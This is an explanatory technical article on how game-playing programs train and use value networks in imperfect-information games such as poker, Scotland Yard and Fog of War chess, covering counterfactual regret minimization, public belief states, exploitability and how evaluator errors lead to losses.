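# Training a game evaluator on the positions that fooled it, in games with hidden information

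## What does an evaluator estimate when part of the game is hidden?

An evaluator, also called a value network, is a learned function, usually a neural network, that estimates what a game situation is worth to each player. Most games run too long for a program to search to the end, so a chess or Go program looks some moves ahead, evaluates the situations it reaches, and uses those values to choose its move. If some of the values are wrong, an opponent can exploit the error by steering play towards those situations. One remedy is to collect the situations where this happened, compute better values for them, and train the evaluator on those values. This is similar to adversarial training, in which engineers train an image classifier on pictures that someone has altered to make it fail.

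In chess and Go, both players see the whole board. In poker, Liar's Dice and Scotland Yard, part of the situation is hidden. Scotland Yard is a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive across a map of London and see his position only in certain rounds. Game theorists call games with hidden information imperfect-information games. Hidden information makes evaluation harder, and it also changes which facts an evaluator needs as input for a position to have a well-defined value. Most of the theory on this point concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one player gains what the other loses.

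### Rock-Paper-Scissors+

Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show the difficulty with a game small enough to solve by hand. Rock-Paper-Scissors+ follows the usual rules, except that the winner receives two points instead of one, and the loser loses two, whenever either player shows Scissors. Player 1 chooses first and keeps the choice secret. Player 2 then chooses. In player 1's points, the outcomes are:

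| Player 1 | Player 2: Rock | Player 2: Paper | Player 2: Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

Each player's best strategy is to choose Rock and Paper with probability 0.4 each and Scissors with probability 0.2. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Against player 2's mix, Rock earns player 1 an average of −0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0, Paper earns 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0, and Scissors earns −0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.

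Suppose player 1 searches one move ahead, as a chess program would. The search stops after player 1's choice, and an evaluator supplies the equilibrium value of each resulting situation, which is zero after Rock, Paper or Scissors. The search cannot recover the equilibrium mix of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 from three zeros, because they make every strategy look equally good. That includes always choosing Rock, which loses a point per game to anyone who notices and answers with Paper. The zeros are the correct equilibrium values, and in chess correct values would be enough. Brown and colleagues trace the failure to an unstated assumption that player 2 keeps to the same mix whatever player 1 does.

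A value does exist once player 1's probabilities become part of the situation. Suppose player 1 chooses Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and player 2 knows these probabilities but not the actual choice. If player 2 answers with Rock, player 1 earns p − 2s on average. The answer Paper gives player 1 2s − r, and the answer Scissors gives 2r − 2p. Player 2 picks whichever is worst for player 1, so the situation is worth

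V(r, p, s) = min(p − 2s, 2s − r, 2r − 2p).

A search that maximises V finds the equilibrium. Weighted by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the three terms sum to zero for any r, p and s. The smallest term therefore can't exceed zero, and it equals zero only if all three do. That requires r = p = 2s, which gives the mix (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Any other mix has a negative value. Equal thirds are worth −1/3, because player 2 answers with Rock. Always playing Rock is worth −1, and always playing Paper is worth −2.

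The slope of V is also useful, because it gives the value of each separate move. V is the minimum of three linear functions, so it is concave and made up of flat pieces. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) shows that the best-response value has this shape in every game that a payoff table can describe. At equal thirds, the formula for V reduces to p − 2s, and its coefficients (0 for r, 1 for p, −2 for s) are what Rock, Paper and Scissors earn when player 2 replies with Rock. A search can use the slope to determine that player 1 should shift weight from Scissors to Paper.

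### Information states, ranges and public belief states

Larger games need the same repair, and describing it requires some terms. An information state is everything one player has seen and done so far, including private information. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two players each roll two dice and show one. A player who looks at their own hidden die still faces six possibilities for the other player's, while someone who sees only the two public dice faces 36 possibilities for the two hidden ones.

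A player's range gives the probability of each private holding the player could have, given the play so far. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, the mix (r, p, s) was player 1's range, since player 1's only private holding is the secret choice. A public belief state combines what all players have seen with the ranges of all players.

To show why this is the right notion of a situation, Brown and colleagues describe a card game and then change it. In the original, each player receives one private card from a deck of 52, and the players take turns to fold, call or raise. In the changed version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probabilities with which they would fold, call and raise for each card they might hold, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for the card they actually hold. Everyone hears the announcement and sees the action, so everyone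 can update the ranges by Bayes' rule. Suppose a player announces that they would always raise with an ace and would raise one time in eight with any other card. If the referee then draws a raise, the probability that the player holds an ace goes from about 8% (4 in 52) to 40%.

The changed game is strategically identical to the original, provided that the players know each other's strategies, and nothing in it is hidden from any player. It is a perfect-information game like chess, but with much larger positions and moves. Describing the two ranges takes 104 probabilities (52 cards for each of two players), and a single move is a list of 156 probabilities, three for each card. In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has one definite value for each player, as a chess position does, but a public history without ranges does not. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026)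 observes that a network with only the public history as input evaluates a position without a well-defined value, while a network that also takes the private card as input evaluates a position that the opponent cannot condition on.

A player's search needs to include hands the player knows they do not hold, because the opponent cannot rule those hands out. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) illustrates this with the end of a small game of Battleships. Each player has one damaged ship left, and the shots so far leave two possible placements for each, so four states fit the public record. Player 1 knows where their own ship is, which narrows the four states to two. If the search starts from only those two, player 1's ship is in the same place in every state, so the simulated opponent plays as if it knew the location and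 sinks the ship at once. Player 1 needs at least three turns to win, so every move looks lost and the search ends up choosing at random, even though player 1 could win. Starting from all four states fixes this. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) notes that programs that plan with a learned model of the rules face the same requirement.

In real play, a program doesn't know its opponent's strategy, so it has to assume one to compute ranges, and that assumption can make it lose even if its evaluator is perfect. Brown and colleagues show this with Rock-Paper-Scissors+. Player 2's program computes a strategy for player 1 and, because the computation is finite, arrives at (0.4001, 0.3999, 0.2). Paper is a best reply to that range, so the program always plays Paper, and an opponent who knows the procedure always plays Scissors and wins two points a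 game. ReBeL, which the same researchers built at Facebook AI Research, avoids this by stopping its computation at a random iteration and using the ranges from that iteration, which yields equilibrium play on average. DeepStack, a poker program from 2017, stores a bound on what the opponent could earn with each hand instead of tracking the opponent's range between moves, and searches for a strategy that respects the bound. These losses come from how the search handles ranges, so no change to the evaluator's training would prevent them.

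### Counterfactual regret minimization and depth-limited search

Most of these programs compute their strategies with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which improves a strategy by playing it against itself. Both players start with an arbitrary strategy, such as a uniform one. On each iteration, CFR computes a counterfactual value for every action in every information state. This is the action's expected result, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent's play would lead to that state if the player always chose actions leading to it. An action's regret is its counterfactual value minus that of the current strategy. CFR sums each action's regrets over all iterations, then plays the action on the next iteration with probability proportional to its total regret, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, it plays uniformly. The strategies from individual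 iterations may never converge, but their average approaches an equilibrium. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík et al., 2021) gives the remaining error after T iterations as on the order of 1/√T.

This plain form of CFR visits the whole game, and two-player poker without a betting limit has more than 10^160 decision points. Depth-limited search therefore builds only the next few moves, runs CFR on them, and uses the evaluator to get values for the situations where it stops, called leaves. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that a limit of four actions reduces the task to at most 10^17 decision points, and that considering only a few bet sizes reduces it further to about 10^7, which one graphics card handles in under five seconds.

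In chess a search needs the value of a leaf once. Here the value depends on the ranges, the ranges depend on the strategies, and CFR changes the strategies on every iteration, so the program has to query the evaluator again for every leaf every time. Rock-Paper-Scissors+ shows how violent the changes can be. Let player 1 start from equal thirds and update by the rule above, with a perfect evaluator that returns the worth of each choice when player 2 makes the best reply to the current range:

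| Iteration | Range (r, p, s) | Player 2's best reply | Value after Rock | Value after Paper | Value after Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | Rock | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| 2 | (0.20, 0.80, 0) | Scissors | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.87, 0.13, 0) | Paper | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| 4 | (0.47, 0.19, 0.33) | Rock | 0 | +1 | −2 |

The value of the leaf after Paper goes from +1 to −2 to 0 and back to +1, although nothing either player can see has changed. None of the four strategies is good by itself, but the average strategy over many more iterations settles at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

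The ranges in the second column matter as much as the values for finding an evaluator's errors. A competent player never holds the range (0.20, 0.80, 0), but the search still evaluates it and uses the result. The evaluator therefore has to be accurate on the ranges that CFR passes through, including many that would never arise between two good players.

### Best response and exploitability

A best response to a strategy is the strategy that wins most against it. Exploitability measures how much a strategy loses to its best response, compared with equilibrium play. For a pair of strategies π = (π₁, π₂) in a two-player zero-sum game, Schmid and colleagues define it as

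exploitability(π) = ½ [ max u₁(π₁′, π₂) + max u₂(π₁, π₂′) ],

where u₁ and u₂ are the players' expected results, the first maximum runs over all strategies π₁′ that player 1 could use against π₂, and the second over all strategies π₂′ that player 2 could use against π₁. At an equilibrium the two maxima cancel and exploitability is zero. One can also measure a single player's strategy, as Kubíček and colleagues do: take the opponent's result with a best response and subtract the opponent's result at equilibrium. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+ the equilibrium result is zero, so player 1's exploitability is simply −V(r, p, s). It comes to 1/3 for equal thirds, 1 for always Rock and 2 for always Paper.

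Exploitability is a worst-case measure, so it can differ sharply from match results. In Rock Paper Scissors, always playing Paper beats an opponent who always plays Rock, yet it is as exploitable as a strategy in that game can be. An equilibrium strategy does not lose to anyone on average over both seats, but it may win less from a weak opponent than a strategy aimed at that opponent's habits would. Calculating exploitability exactly means finding the best response in the whole game, which is feasible only when the game is small. Schmid and colleagues did it for Leduc poker, a miniature benchmark game, and for Scotland Yard on a small map. For full-size games, researchers instead measure how much a strategy loses to a particular attacker, which gives a lower bound on its exploitability.

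### Kinds of evaluator

DeepStack's poker evaluator takes a public belief state as input. Moravčík and colleagues sort the possible hands into 1,000 groups of similar hands, then give their network the pot size, the public cards and both players' ranges over those groups. The network outputs a counterfactual value for every hand each player might hold, as a fraction of the pot. A final step adjusts these values so that the two players' totals sum to zero, as they must in a zero-sum game. In effect, the input describes a new poker game with its own odds of being dealt each hand, and the output estimates what each hand would be worth in that game.

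ReBeL and Student of Games, a program that plays chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, use the same type of evaluator as DeepStack, with one value per information state. The main difference is that DeepStack's network learned from random poker situations, while the two later programs learned from self-play. Student of Games also has its network suggest a strategy for each information state, to guide the search. *PokaiTrainer* (2026), a program for competitive Pokémon battles, still uses this design. It runs CFR over public belief states with a network that returns one value for each hidden configuration the opponent could have. It keeps a range only for the opponent and treats its own configuration as known to both players, which favors the opponent but makes the problem smaller.

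Each public belief state has a single value, V, but CFR also needs a value for each information state, because it has to know which holdings are doing well and which badly. Brown and colleagues prove that these separate values describe the slope of V in any two-player zero-sum game. They need not be unique. At the range (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), every reply is equally good for player 2. If player 2 replies with the equilibrium mix, Rock, Paper and Scissors are worth 0, 0 and 0 to player 1; if player 2 replies with Rock, they are worth 0, +1 and −2. Both lists average to zero under the range, and both are correct. This makes it hard to say what the corrected value of a misjudged situation should be. Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019), in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, prove that several suitable value functions can exist for the same game, although they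 had no trouble from this when they trained networks in three domains. They also prove that an evaluator can compute optimal values from a whole public state but, in general, not from any smaller part of the game.

A different design leaves out the ranges and gives each leaf several values, one for each way the opponent might continue. Brown and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as multi-valued states. When the search reaches a leaf, the opponent makes one last choice among a few complete strategies for the rest of the game, and the evaluator supplies the expected result for each. The opponent must make the same choice in all situations that look the same to them. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, the continuations are Rock, Paper and Scissors, so the three values of each leaf are a row of the payoff table, and the search recovers the equilibrium from the three rows. If player 2 could choose separately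 at each leaf, their choice could depend on player 1's hidden move, and the leaves would be worth −1, −2 and −2 to player 1.

With enough continuations the method is exact. In poker, fewer than ten worked well in practice, partly because the opponent chooses again at each leaf, so ten options at each of 100 separate information states give 10^100 combined strategies. The resulting poker program ran on a four-core processor with 16 GB of memory and beat two earlier champions. The method can fail when the list omits a continuation. If player 2's list in Rock-Paper-Scissors+ omits Scissors, the search settles on Paper with probability 0.8 and Scissors with 0.2, and rates that strategy at +0.4 points a game. Against an opponent who does play Scissors, the strategy loses 1.6 points a game, even though every value the evaluator supplied was correct. Kubíček and colleagues train a network to produce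 such lists of values for games where nobody could tabulate them. Kovařík and colleagues show that the two designs belong to one theory, in which multi-valued states are a value function that is optimal against a restricted set of opponents.

Public belief states can't be used in some games because the ranges would be too long. The input to ReBeL's networks grows with the number of information states that fit the public record, and Brown and colleagues concede that this makes the method unworkable in Recon Chess, where the players share almost no knowledge. Student of Games has the same limit. A common alternative is to sample some of the possible states and evaluate each as if nothing were hidden. *MAPLE* (2026) uses this approach and describes its main drawback, which is that states sampled uniformly are often far from the true one, making the evaluations inaccurate or inconsistent.

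The most successful program to evaluate single positions is Obscuro, which plays Fog of War chess. In this variant, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, calculate that a belief-state method would have to cover a set of up to 10^18 positions, compared with about 1.6 million in two-player Texas hold'em. Obscuro keeps a list of the positions that fit its own observations, usually no more than a million, and samples at most a few hundred of them each turn. From these it builds a game tree that accounts for what each side can see, and runs a variant of CFR on the tree as it grows. At the leaves it calls Stockfish 14, an ordinary chess engine, which scores each board as though both players could see all of it. Stockfish's evaluation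 uses a neural network, but nobody trained that network on Fog of War chess.

Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against people of varying strength and 16 of 20 against the player who then led the chess.com ranking, even though single positions have no proper value. Search depth probably explains much of this success. Even in Rock-Paper-Scissors+, the problem disappears when the search looks two moves ahead instead of one, because it then includes player 2's reply and needs no evaluator. Obscuro's search tree accounts for bluffing and concealment in the moves it contains, and the program treats the board as fully visible only beyond them. An experiment supports this explanation. Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a crude formula that counts material and visible squares, and this version still scored 55% against the best earlier program. It scored only about 18% against the full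 program, so the evaluator also matters a good deal.

Retraining cannot remove the fault at the leaves, though, while the evaluator's input is a single position. In the table of iterations above, the leaf after Paper was worth +1, −2 and 0 in turn. An evaluator that receives only "player 1 chose Paper" must return the same number each time, so any correction its trainers pick will be wrong on the next iteration. Zhang and Sandholm expect more complex games to need something else. They suggest training an evaluator by reinforcement learning on the hidden-information game itself, letting the opponent choose among continuations at each leaf, or both.

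## How does an error in the evaluator become a losing strategy?

A search picks the option with the highest estimated value. An option can have the highest estimate because it is good or because the evaluator has overrated it, and the search cannot distinguish the two cases. It therefore tends to pick overrated options, even when the evaluator underestimates as often as it overestimates.

Suppose a program can choose between an option worth 0, which the evaluator rates correctly, and one or more others, each worth −0.05. The evaluator rates each of the others 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal probability and independently, so its average error is zero. With one such option, the search picks it half the time. With ten, at least one is rated +0.05 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, so the search almost always gives up 0.05.

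A short calculation shows how large the loss can be. Let V(x) be the true value of option x and V̂(x) its estimate. Let x* be the best option and x̂ the one the search chooses. Then

V(x*) − V(x̂) = [V(x*) − V̂(x*)] + [V̂(x*) − V̂(x̂)] + [V̂(x̂) − V(x̂)].

The first bracket is the underestimate at the best option, and the last is the overestimate at the chosen one. The middle bracket can't be positive, because the search chose x̂ for having the highest estimate. Dropping it gives

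loss ≤ overestimate at the chosen option + underestimate at the best option.

A player who picks the option with the highest estimate loses at most the amount by which the evaluator overrates that option plus the amount by which it underrates the best one. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the loss is at most 2ε. Either amount can be negative. If the evaluator overrates both options, for example, the two errors partly cancel and do less harm.

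### A single error in Rock-Paper-Scissors+

In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, the options are player 1's mixes of Rock, Paper and Scissors. The equilibrium mix (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) is worth 0. The mix (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is worth −0.2, since player 1 loses an average of 0.2 a game to either Rock or Paper and gains only against Scissors. If an evaluator is right everywhere except at this second mix, which it rates +0.1, the search picks that mix because no other is rated above 0. An opponent who answers with Rock or Paper then wins an average of 0.2 a game. The overestimate is 0.3 and the equilibrium mix has no error, so the inequality bounds the loss at 0.3. The actual loss is smaller by 0.1, the size of the middle bracket that the inequality drops.

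An error in the evaluator does harm only if it is large enough to make the search leave the equilibrium, which is worth 0. Beyond that threshold, the loss depends on the true value of what the search chooses instead, and a larger error doesn't increase it. If that true value is −0.2, a rating of −0.01 is too high by 0.19 but loses nothing, because the search still chooses the equilibrium. A rating of +0.01 loses 0.2 points a game, and so does a rating of +5. Always playing Paper would lose 2 points a game, but the search would choose it only if the evaluator overrated it by more than 2 points.

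An error like this can come from computing a training target with too few iterations. Suppose the target for (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is the average value that CFR finds while it works out player 2's reply. CFR starts player 2 on a uniform reply, which includes far too much Scissors, and then switches to an even mix of Rock and Paper. After one iteration the target is +0.13, which is higher than the equilibrium's rating of 0. It falls to −0.03 after two iterations, −0.167 after ten, −0.183 after 20 and −0.192 after 40. All five targets are too high for player 1 because they include the first iteration, in which player 2 replied badly.

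CFR works with the values of separate moves rather than comparing finished mixes, so an evaluator error enters as a wrong value for Rock, Paper or Scissors. If the evaluator adds a fixed bonus of 0.9 points to Rock at every range, CFR still arrives at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), although its estimated winnings are too high. The value function V has a sharp peak at the equilibrium, and a moderate tilt doesn't move the maximum. If the bonus is 1.2 points, CFR arrives at (0.8, 0, 0.2), which has estimated winnings of 0.56 a game but loses 0.4 to Rock or Paper. Making the error a third larger therefore raises the loss from zero to twice the loss at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The inequality still holds, since the evaluator overrates the chosen mix by 0.96 and the equilibrium by 0.48, so the loss can be at most 0.48.

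### Underestimated positions

Now suppose the evaluator is right about most mixes but subtracts 0.3 from the value of every mix in which Rock has a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. The equilibrium is in this range, so the evaluator rates it at −0.3. The search instead picks (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), just outside the range, which the evaluator correctly rates at −0.1. Player 1 loses 0.1 a game, entirely because the evaluator underestimates the equilibrium.

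Play exposes overestimates more readily than underestimates. When the search picks the overrated mix (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the evaluator's estimate is +0.1 a game, but the actual result against a good opponent is −0.2. When the search avoids the underrated region, it gets results only for (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which agree with the evaluator's estimate. A program that trains only on positions its own best play reaches could continue indefinitely without any results from the region where the evaluator is wrong. Training programs therefore have to explore, for example by making some moves at random.

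Play doesn't always correct an overestimate either, because the results reveal it only if the opponent finds the reply that exploits it. Against an opponent who keeps choosing Scissors, for example, the mix (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) earns an average of 0.8 a game, which would make the rating of +0.1 look too low.

### The same error from the other side

In a two-player zero-sum game, a value that is too high for one player is too low for the other. DeepStack's final layer enforces this relation by making the two players' totals sum to zero. If the totals are +0.10 and +0.04, they sum to 0.14, so the layer subtracts 0.07 from each player's values, and the totals become +0.03 and −0.03. The totals are then consistent, but they can still be wrong. If the situation is worth 0, the network overrates it for player 1 by 0.03 and underrates it for player 2 by the same amount.

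If the evaluator overrates a situation for player 1, the effect depends on which player decides whether to enter it. If player 1 decides, a program playing as player 1 enters when it had a better option. If player 2 decides, a program playing as player 2 stays out and may take a worse option. An error in the opposite direction draws player 2 in and keeps player 1 out. A program that uses one evaluator for both seats can therefore lose in two ways from a single error.

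The program also uses its evaluator to simulate the opponent. If the evaluator underestimates how good a situation is for the opponent, the simulated opponent avoids it. The program then computes its strategy as though real opponents would avoid it too, but a real opponent can still enter it.

The total can also be correct when the separate values are wrong. For example, a player might be equally likely to hold a strong hand worth +0.5 and a weak one worth −0.5. If the network returns +0.7 and −0.7, the total is still right, so the zero-sum layer changes nothing. But the search will overrate lines that the player takes with strong hands and underrate those taken with weak ones, so it will probably bluff too little. An opponent can profit by folding whenever the player bets.

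### How the error adds up over a game

A poker or Scotland Yard program searches again at each decision, so errors can also pass from one search to the next. DeepStack and Student of Games both use bounds on the opponent's earnings that come from an earlier search, which relied on the evaluator. No strategy can meet the bounds if they are too low. If they are too high, the next search can choose a strategy that meets them but concedes more to the opponent than the old one did.

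Schmid and colleagues prove a limit on the total damage for Student of Games. The exploitability of the strategy it plays is at most

(5D + 2) (Fε + NU√(A/T)).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D | number of times the program searches again after its first search |
| F | limit on the number of leaves where the search uses the evaluator (the detailed proof adds up the leaves of all the search trees) |
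| ε | limit on the evaluator's error at a leaf |
| N | limit on the number of a player's information states inside the tree, where the search computes a strategy |
| U | largest difference in value between any two strategies at any information state |
| A | largest number of actions at any information state |
| T | number of CFR iterations in each search |

The factor 5D + 2 comes from adding up the errors. The first search adds the expression in the second bracket twice, once for each player's remaining regret. Each later search adds it at most five more times: twice for the players' regrets in the new search, once for regret left over from the previous search, and twice for carried-forward bounds that are too low or too high. The limit therefore grows linearly with the number of searches.

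As an invented example of what more computation can do, let D = 2, F = 10, ε = 0.001, N = 20, U = 1 and A = 4, so that 5D + 2 = 12.

| Iterations T | Evaluator term, 12Fε | Search term, 12NU√(A/T) | Limit on exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 48 | 48.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 4.8 | 4.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.12 | 0.048 | 0.168 |

More iterations shrink the search term towards zero but leave the evaluator term at 0.12. Only a better evaluator, fewer leaves or fewer searches can reduce the evaluator term. The calculation assumes that the tree stays the same size, but Student of Games adds situations to its tree as it runs. A larger tree usually has more leaves, so a longer search can raise F. Halving the search term takes four times as many iterations, and because every iteration goes through a tree that keeps growing, the total computation can increase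 sixteenfold.

The limit is much too loose to predict results. With one point at stake, the limits in the first two rows of the table don't rule out any result, and Student of Games ran only 400 iterations per search in its Scotland Yard matches. The limit is loose partly because the proof counts each leaf's error in full, as if the player were certain to reach that leaf, though many leaves are rarely reached in real play.

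Measurements on small games still agree with the general pattern. Schmid and colleagues saved networks at different stages of a single training run and calculated the exploitability of the resulting play in Leduc poker and on a small Scotland Yard map, with 50 random seeds for each setting. Exploitability dropped fairly quickly with training, and for a given network it was lower when the program searched more. The experiment doesn't isolate the two terms, because extra search both lengthened the computation and enlarged the tree.

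Two earlier programs have similar guarantees. For DeepStack, Moravčík and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's error is below ε and each search runs T iterations, exploitability is below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. For ReBeL, Brown and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's error is at most δ at every leaf, the resulting strategy is within δC₁ + δC₂/√T of equilibrium, where C₁ and C₂ also depend on the game.

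The version of DeepStack that played professionals searched only a few bet sizes, which Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge voids the theorem's guarantee. An opponent might therefore profit from bets that the search left out, even if every value at the leaves were perfect.

### What counts as an error

The theorems need a definition of ε that is less strict than the obvious one, which compares the evaluator's output with the values under perfect play from that point on. Schmid and colleagues explain the difficulty using a version of matching pennies in which player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails, player 2 then guesses, and player 1 wins a point if the two match and loses one otherwise.

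Suppose player 1 chooses heads with probability 0.501. Player 2's only best reply is to always choose tails, which makes heads worth −1 to player 1 and tails +1. An evaluator that returns 0 for both is off by a total of 2, in a game where nobody can win more than 1. But both zeros are correct if player 2 chooses heads and tails equally often, and doing so wins player 2 only 0.002 less on average than the best reply. If the probability of heads falls to 0.499, the best reply switches to heads and the correct values become +1 and −1. A network would have to reproduce this jump exactly to count as accurate under the strict definition used in DeepStack's analysis.

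The more detailed version of the Student of Games theorem therefore replaces ε with the sum ε + ξ. It compares the evaluator with a nearly optimal strategy for the rest of the game. ε is now the most that a player could gain by deviating from that strategy, and ξ is the distance between the evaluator's output and that strategy's values. For the two zeros in matching pennies, ε = 0.002 and ξ = 0. To calculate ξ, the theorem adds up the absolute errors over all of a player's information states, so the poker network with +0.7 and −0.7 would count as inaccurate even though its total is right.

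This definition ignores some harmless differences, but it still measures the worst case, since both quantities are maxima over every public situation and every pair of ranges. The proof requires this because even a range that appears in only one iteration of CFR affects the regrets that determine later ranges.

### Average error and worst-case error

Training minimises average error over a set of examples, but an evaluator with a low average error can still have a large error on one of them. Suppose someone tests the evaluator from the single-error example on all 66 mixes whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1. The average error is 0.3/66, or about 0.0045. With multiples of 0.01 there are 5,151 mixes, and the average error is almost 80 times smaller, below 0.0001. In both cases the search, choosing among the mixes used in the test, picks the bad one and loses 0.2 a game.

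An average also depends on which positions go into it. Brown and colleagues trained one network on randomly generated public belief states and another through self-play, then used each in a shortened version of no-limit Texas hold'em. The self-play network reduced exploitability to the level that about 125 iterations of CFR on the full game would reach. The network trained on random states learned nothing useful. Brown and colleagues compare training on random states to teaching a Go program with randomly placed stones, since nearly all the positions would be irrelevant to real games. DeepStack learned from random situations, but it relied on poker knowledge to choose them and to simplify the input.

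The theorems require more accuracy than good play needs. Brown and colleagues note that a leaf's value doesn't matter if the leaf can be reached only when both players depart from their strategies. But if one player can reach it by departing alone, an opponent who knows about an error there can aim for it, however rarely the leaf comes up in ordinary games. No fixed test set is enough to establish whether a large game has such an error. A low average error on positions from self-play is evidence that the program will do well against opponents who play as it does, but much weaker evidence that it will do well against an opponent who is looking for its errors.

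### Separating evaluator error from other errors

The searches described so far use the true rules of the game. LAMIR, the program in *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, instead learns the rules from recorded games. It also merges similar information states, so that each player has at most L of them in each public situation. A losing strategy can therefore come from merging states that a player should treat differently (abstraction error), from mistakes in the learned rules, or from errors in the evaluator.

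The study tells these apart in two bidding games that are small enough for exact exploitability. In Goofspiel, both players secretly bid one of their cards for a prize card each round. In Oshi-Zumo, they bid coins to push a fighter towards the opponent's edge of the board. Each configuration had ten training runs of 100,000 games, and the same trained networks went through three tests:

| Test | Rules | Merged states | Evaluator | Errors that can appear |
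|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping only | true | yes | none | abstraction |
| Learned game, solved to the end | learned | yes | none | abstraction and rules |
| Full program, searching one move ahead | learned | yes | yes | all three |

In Goofspiel with five cards each, the largest public situation has 30 information states per player. In the first test, with L = 30, the learned grouping matched the game's real structure. The full program was still exploitable, mainly because its learned rules mispredicted some rewards. In Oshi-Zumo, a public situation can contain 625 information states, but five groups were enough to capture the game when the program grouped states by their legal moves.

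In some settings, chiefly in Oshi-Zumo, the one-move search with an evaluator was less exploitable than solving the learned game to the end. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* attributes this to poor groupings whose mistakes appeared only later in the game, where a one-move search does not reach. The difference between the second and third tests therefore does not measure evaluator error alone, since using an evaluator can add mistakes while also letting the search avoid those caused by poor groupings.

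The training targets for LAMIR's evaluator are also biased, because it learns values for merged states, each of which can stand for several real situations that occur with different frequencies. Even a network that fit these targets perfectly would learn biased values. A standard statistical correction for the bias made no significant difference in the experiments, possibly because this evaluator, which assigns several values to each leaf, is already approximate.

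A program like this can lose a game even when the evaluator isn't at fault. If the learned rules wrongly award a point for a bid, the search adds that point before it calls the evaluator, so correcting the evaluator's value for the next position doesn't fix the mistake. If the program has merged two states that need different values, the evaluator receives the same input for both and can be right about at most one of them.

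## How does self-play find the positions the evaluator gets wrong?

Training can correct the evaluator's value for a position only if the training data contains that position or a similar one. ReBeL and Student of Games get their data by playing against themselves and storing positions from their searches. Neither program checks whether the evaluator was wrong about a position before storing it. The data will include some fooled positions, meaning positions whose value the evaluator misjudged in a way that an opponent could exploit, but it doesn't distinguish them from the rest. The number of fooled positions stored depends on which positions the searches reach.

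Self-play is not the only possible source of data. DeepStack learned from random situations and still beat professional players.

### Random situations: DeepStack and Supremus

Texas hold'em reveals three public cards on the flop, a fourth on the turn and a fifth on the river, with a round of betting after each stage. Moravčík and colleagues trained one network for situations just after the turn card and another for situations just after the flop. For the turn network, they generated 10 million situations, each with its own public cards, pot size and pair of ranges, and solved them all to the end of the game, allowing only a few bet sizes. This took more than 175 years of processor-core time. They trained the flop network on 1 million situations, which they solved using the turn network to estimate values at the leaves.

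The ranges needed the most care because Moravčík and colleagues wanted the data to cover whatever CFR might encounter. Their procedure sorts a player's possible hands by strength (the chance of beating a random hand) and splits them into a weaker and a stronger half. It divides the total probability randomly between the halves, then repeats this within each half until it reaches single hands. With four hands, for example, the weaker pair might get 0.3 and the stronger pair 0.7. The 0.3 might then split into 0.1 and 0.2, and the 0.7 into 0.6 and 0.1, giving the range (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1).

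A simpler method, picking uniformly from all possible ranges, would produce ranges that look much alike. After the turn card, a player can hold 1,128 different hands, and the stronger half of them would get between 45% and 55% of the probability more than 99.9% of the time. Real betting produces lopsided ranges, because players raise with some hands and fold others. Under DeepStack's procedure, the stronger half's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so in half of the ranges either the weaker or the stronger hands have more than three quarters of the probability.

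Moravčík and colleagues also drew on poker experience for the pot sizes, choosing them to resemble those in earlier programs' games. But DeepStack's own play had no influence on the data. If one of its searches relied on a badly misjudged situation, no later step would add that situation to the training set.

DeepStack still won by a wide margin. Over 44,852 hands against 33 professionals, it gained an average of 0.49 big blinds a hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand), where professionals regard 0.05 as a sizeable margin. An evaluator can therefore support strong play without training on its own mistakes. But the match tested the evaluator less severely than the margin suggests, because DeepStack relied on it only in the first two of the four betting rounds and searched to the end of the game in the other two. Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020),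 in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, also note that many of the human opponents played far from what experts consider sound strategy.

Zarick and colleagues built Supremus, a program with the same network design as DeepStack. They replaced DeepStack's version of CFR with one that converges faster, ran more iterations per search, enlarged the search, used an evaluator at the end of every betting round except the last, and trained on far more data. For comparison, they rebuilt DeepStack. The rebuilt turn and flop networks had lower errors than the originals on situations kept out of training, but the rebuilt program lost 0.063 big blinds a hand over 150,000 hands to Slumbot, a strong program that plays from a precomputed table. The standard error was 0.040, so the loss may be partly luck. Supremus beat Slumbot by 0.176 big blinds a hand, according to a comparison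 that Schmid and colleagues compiled. The difference between the two results reflects all the changes, so it doesn't show how much the extra data contributed.

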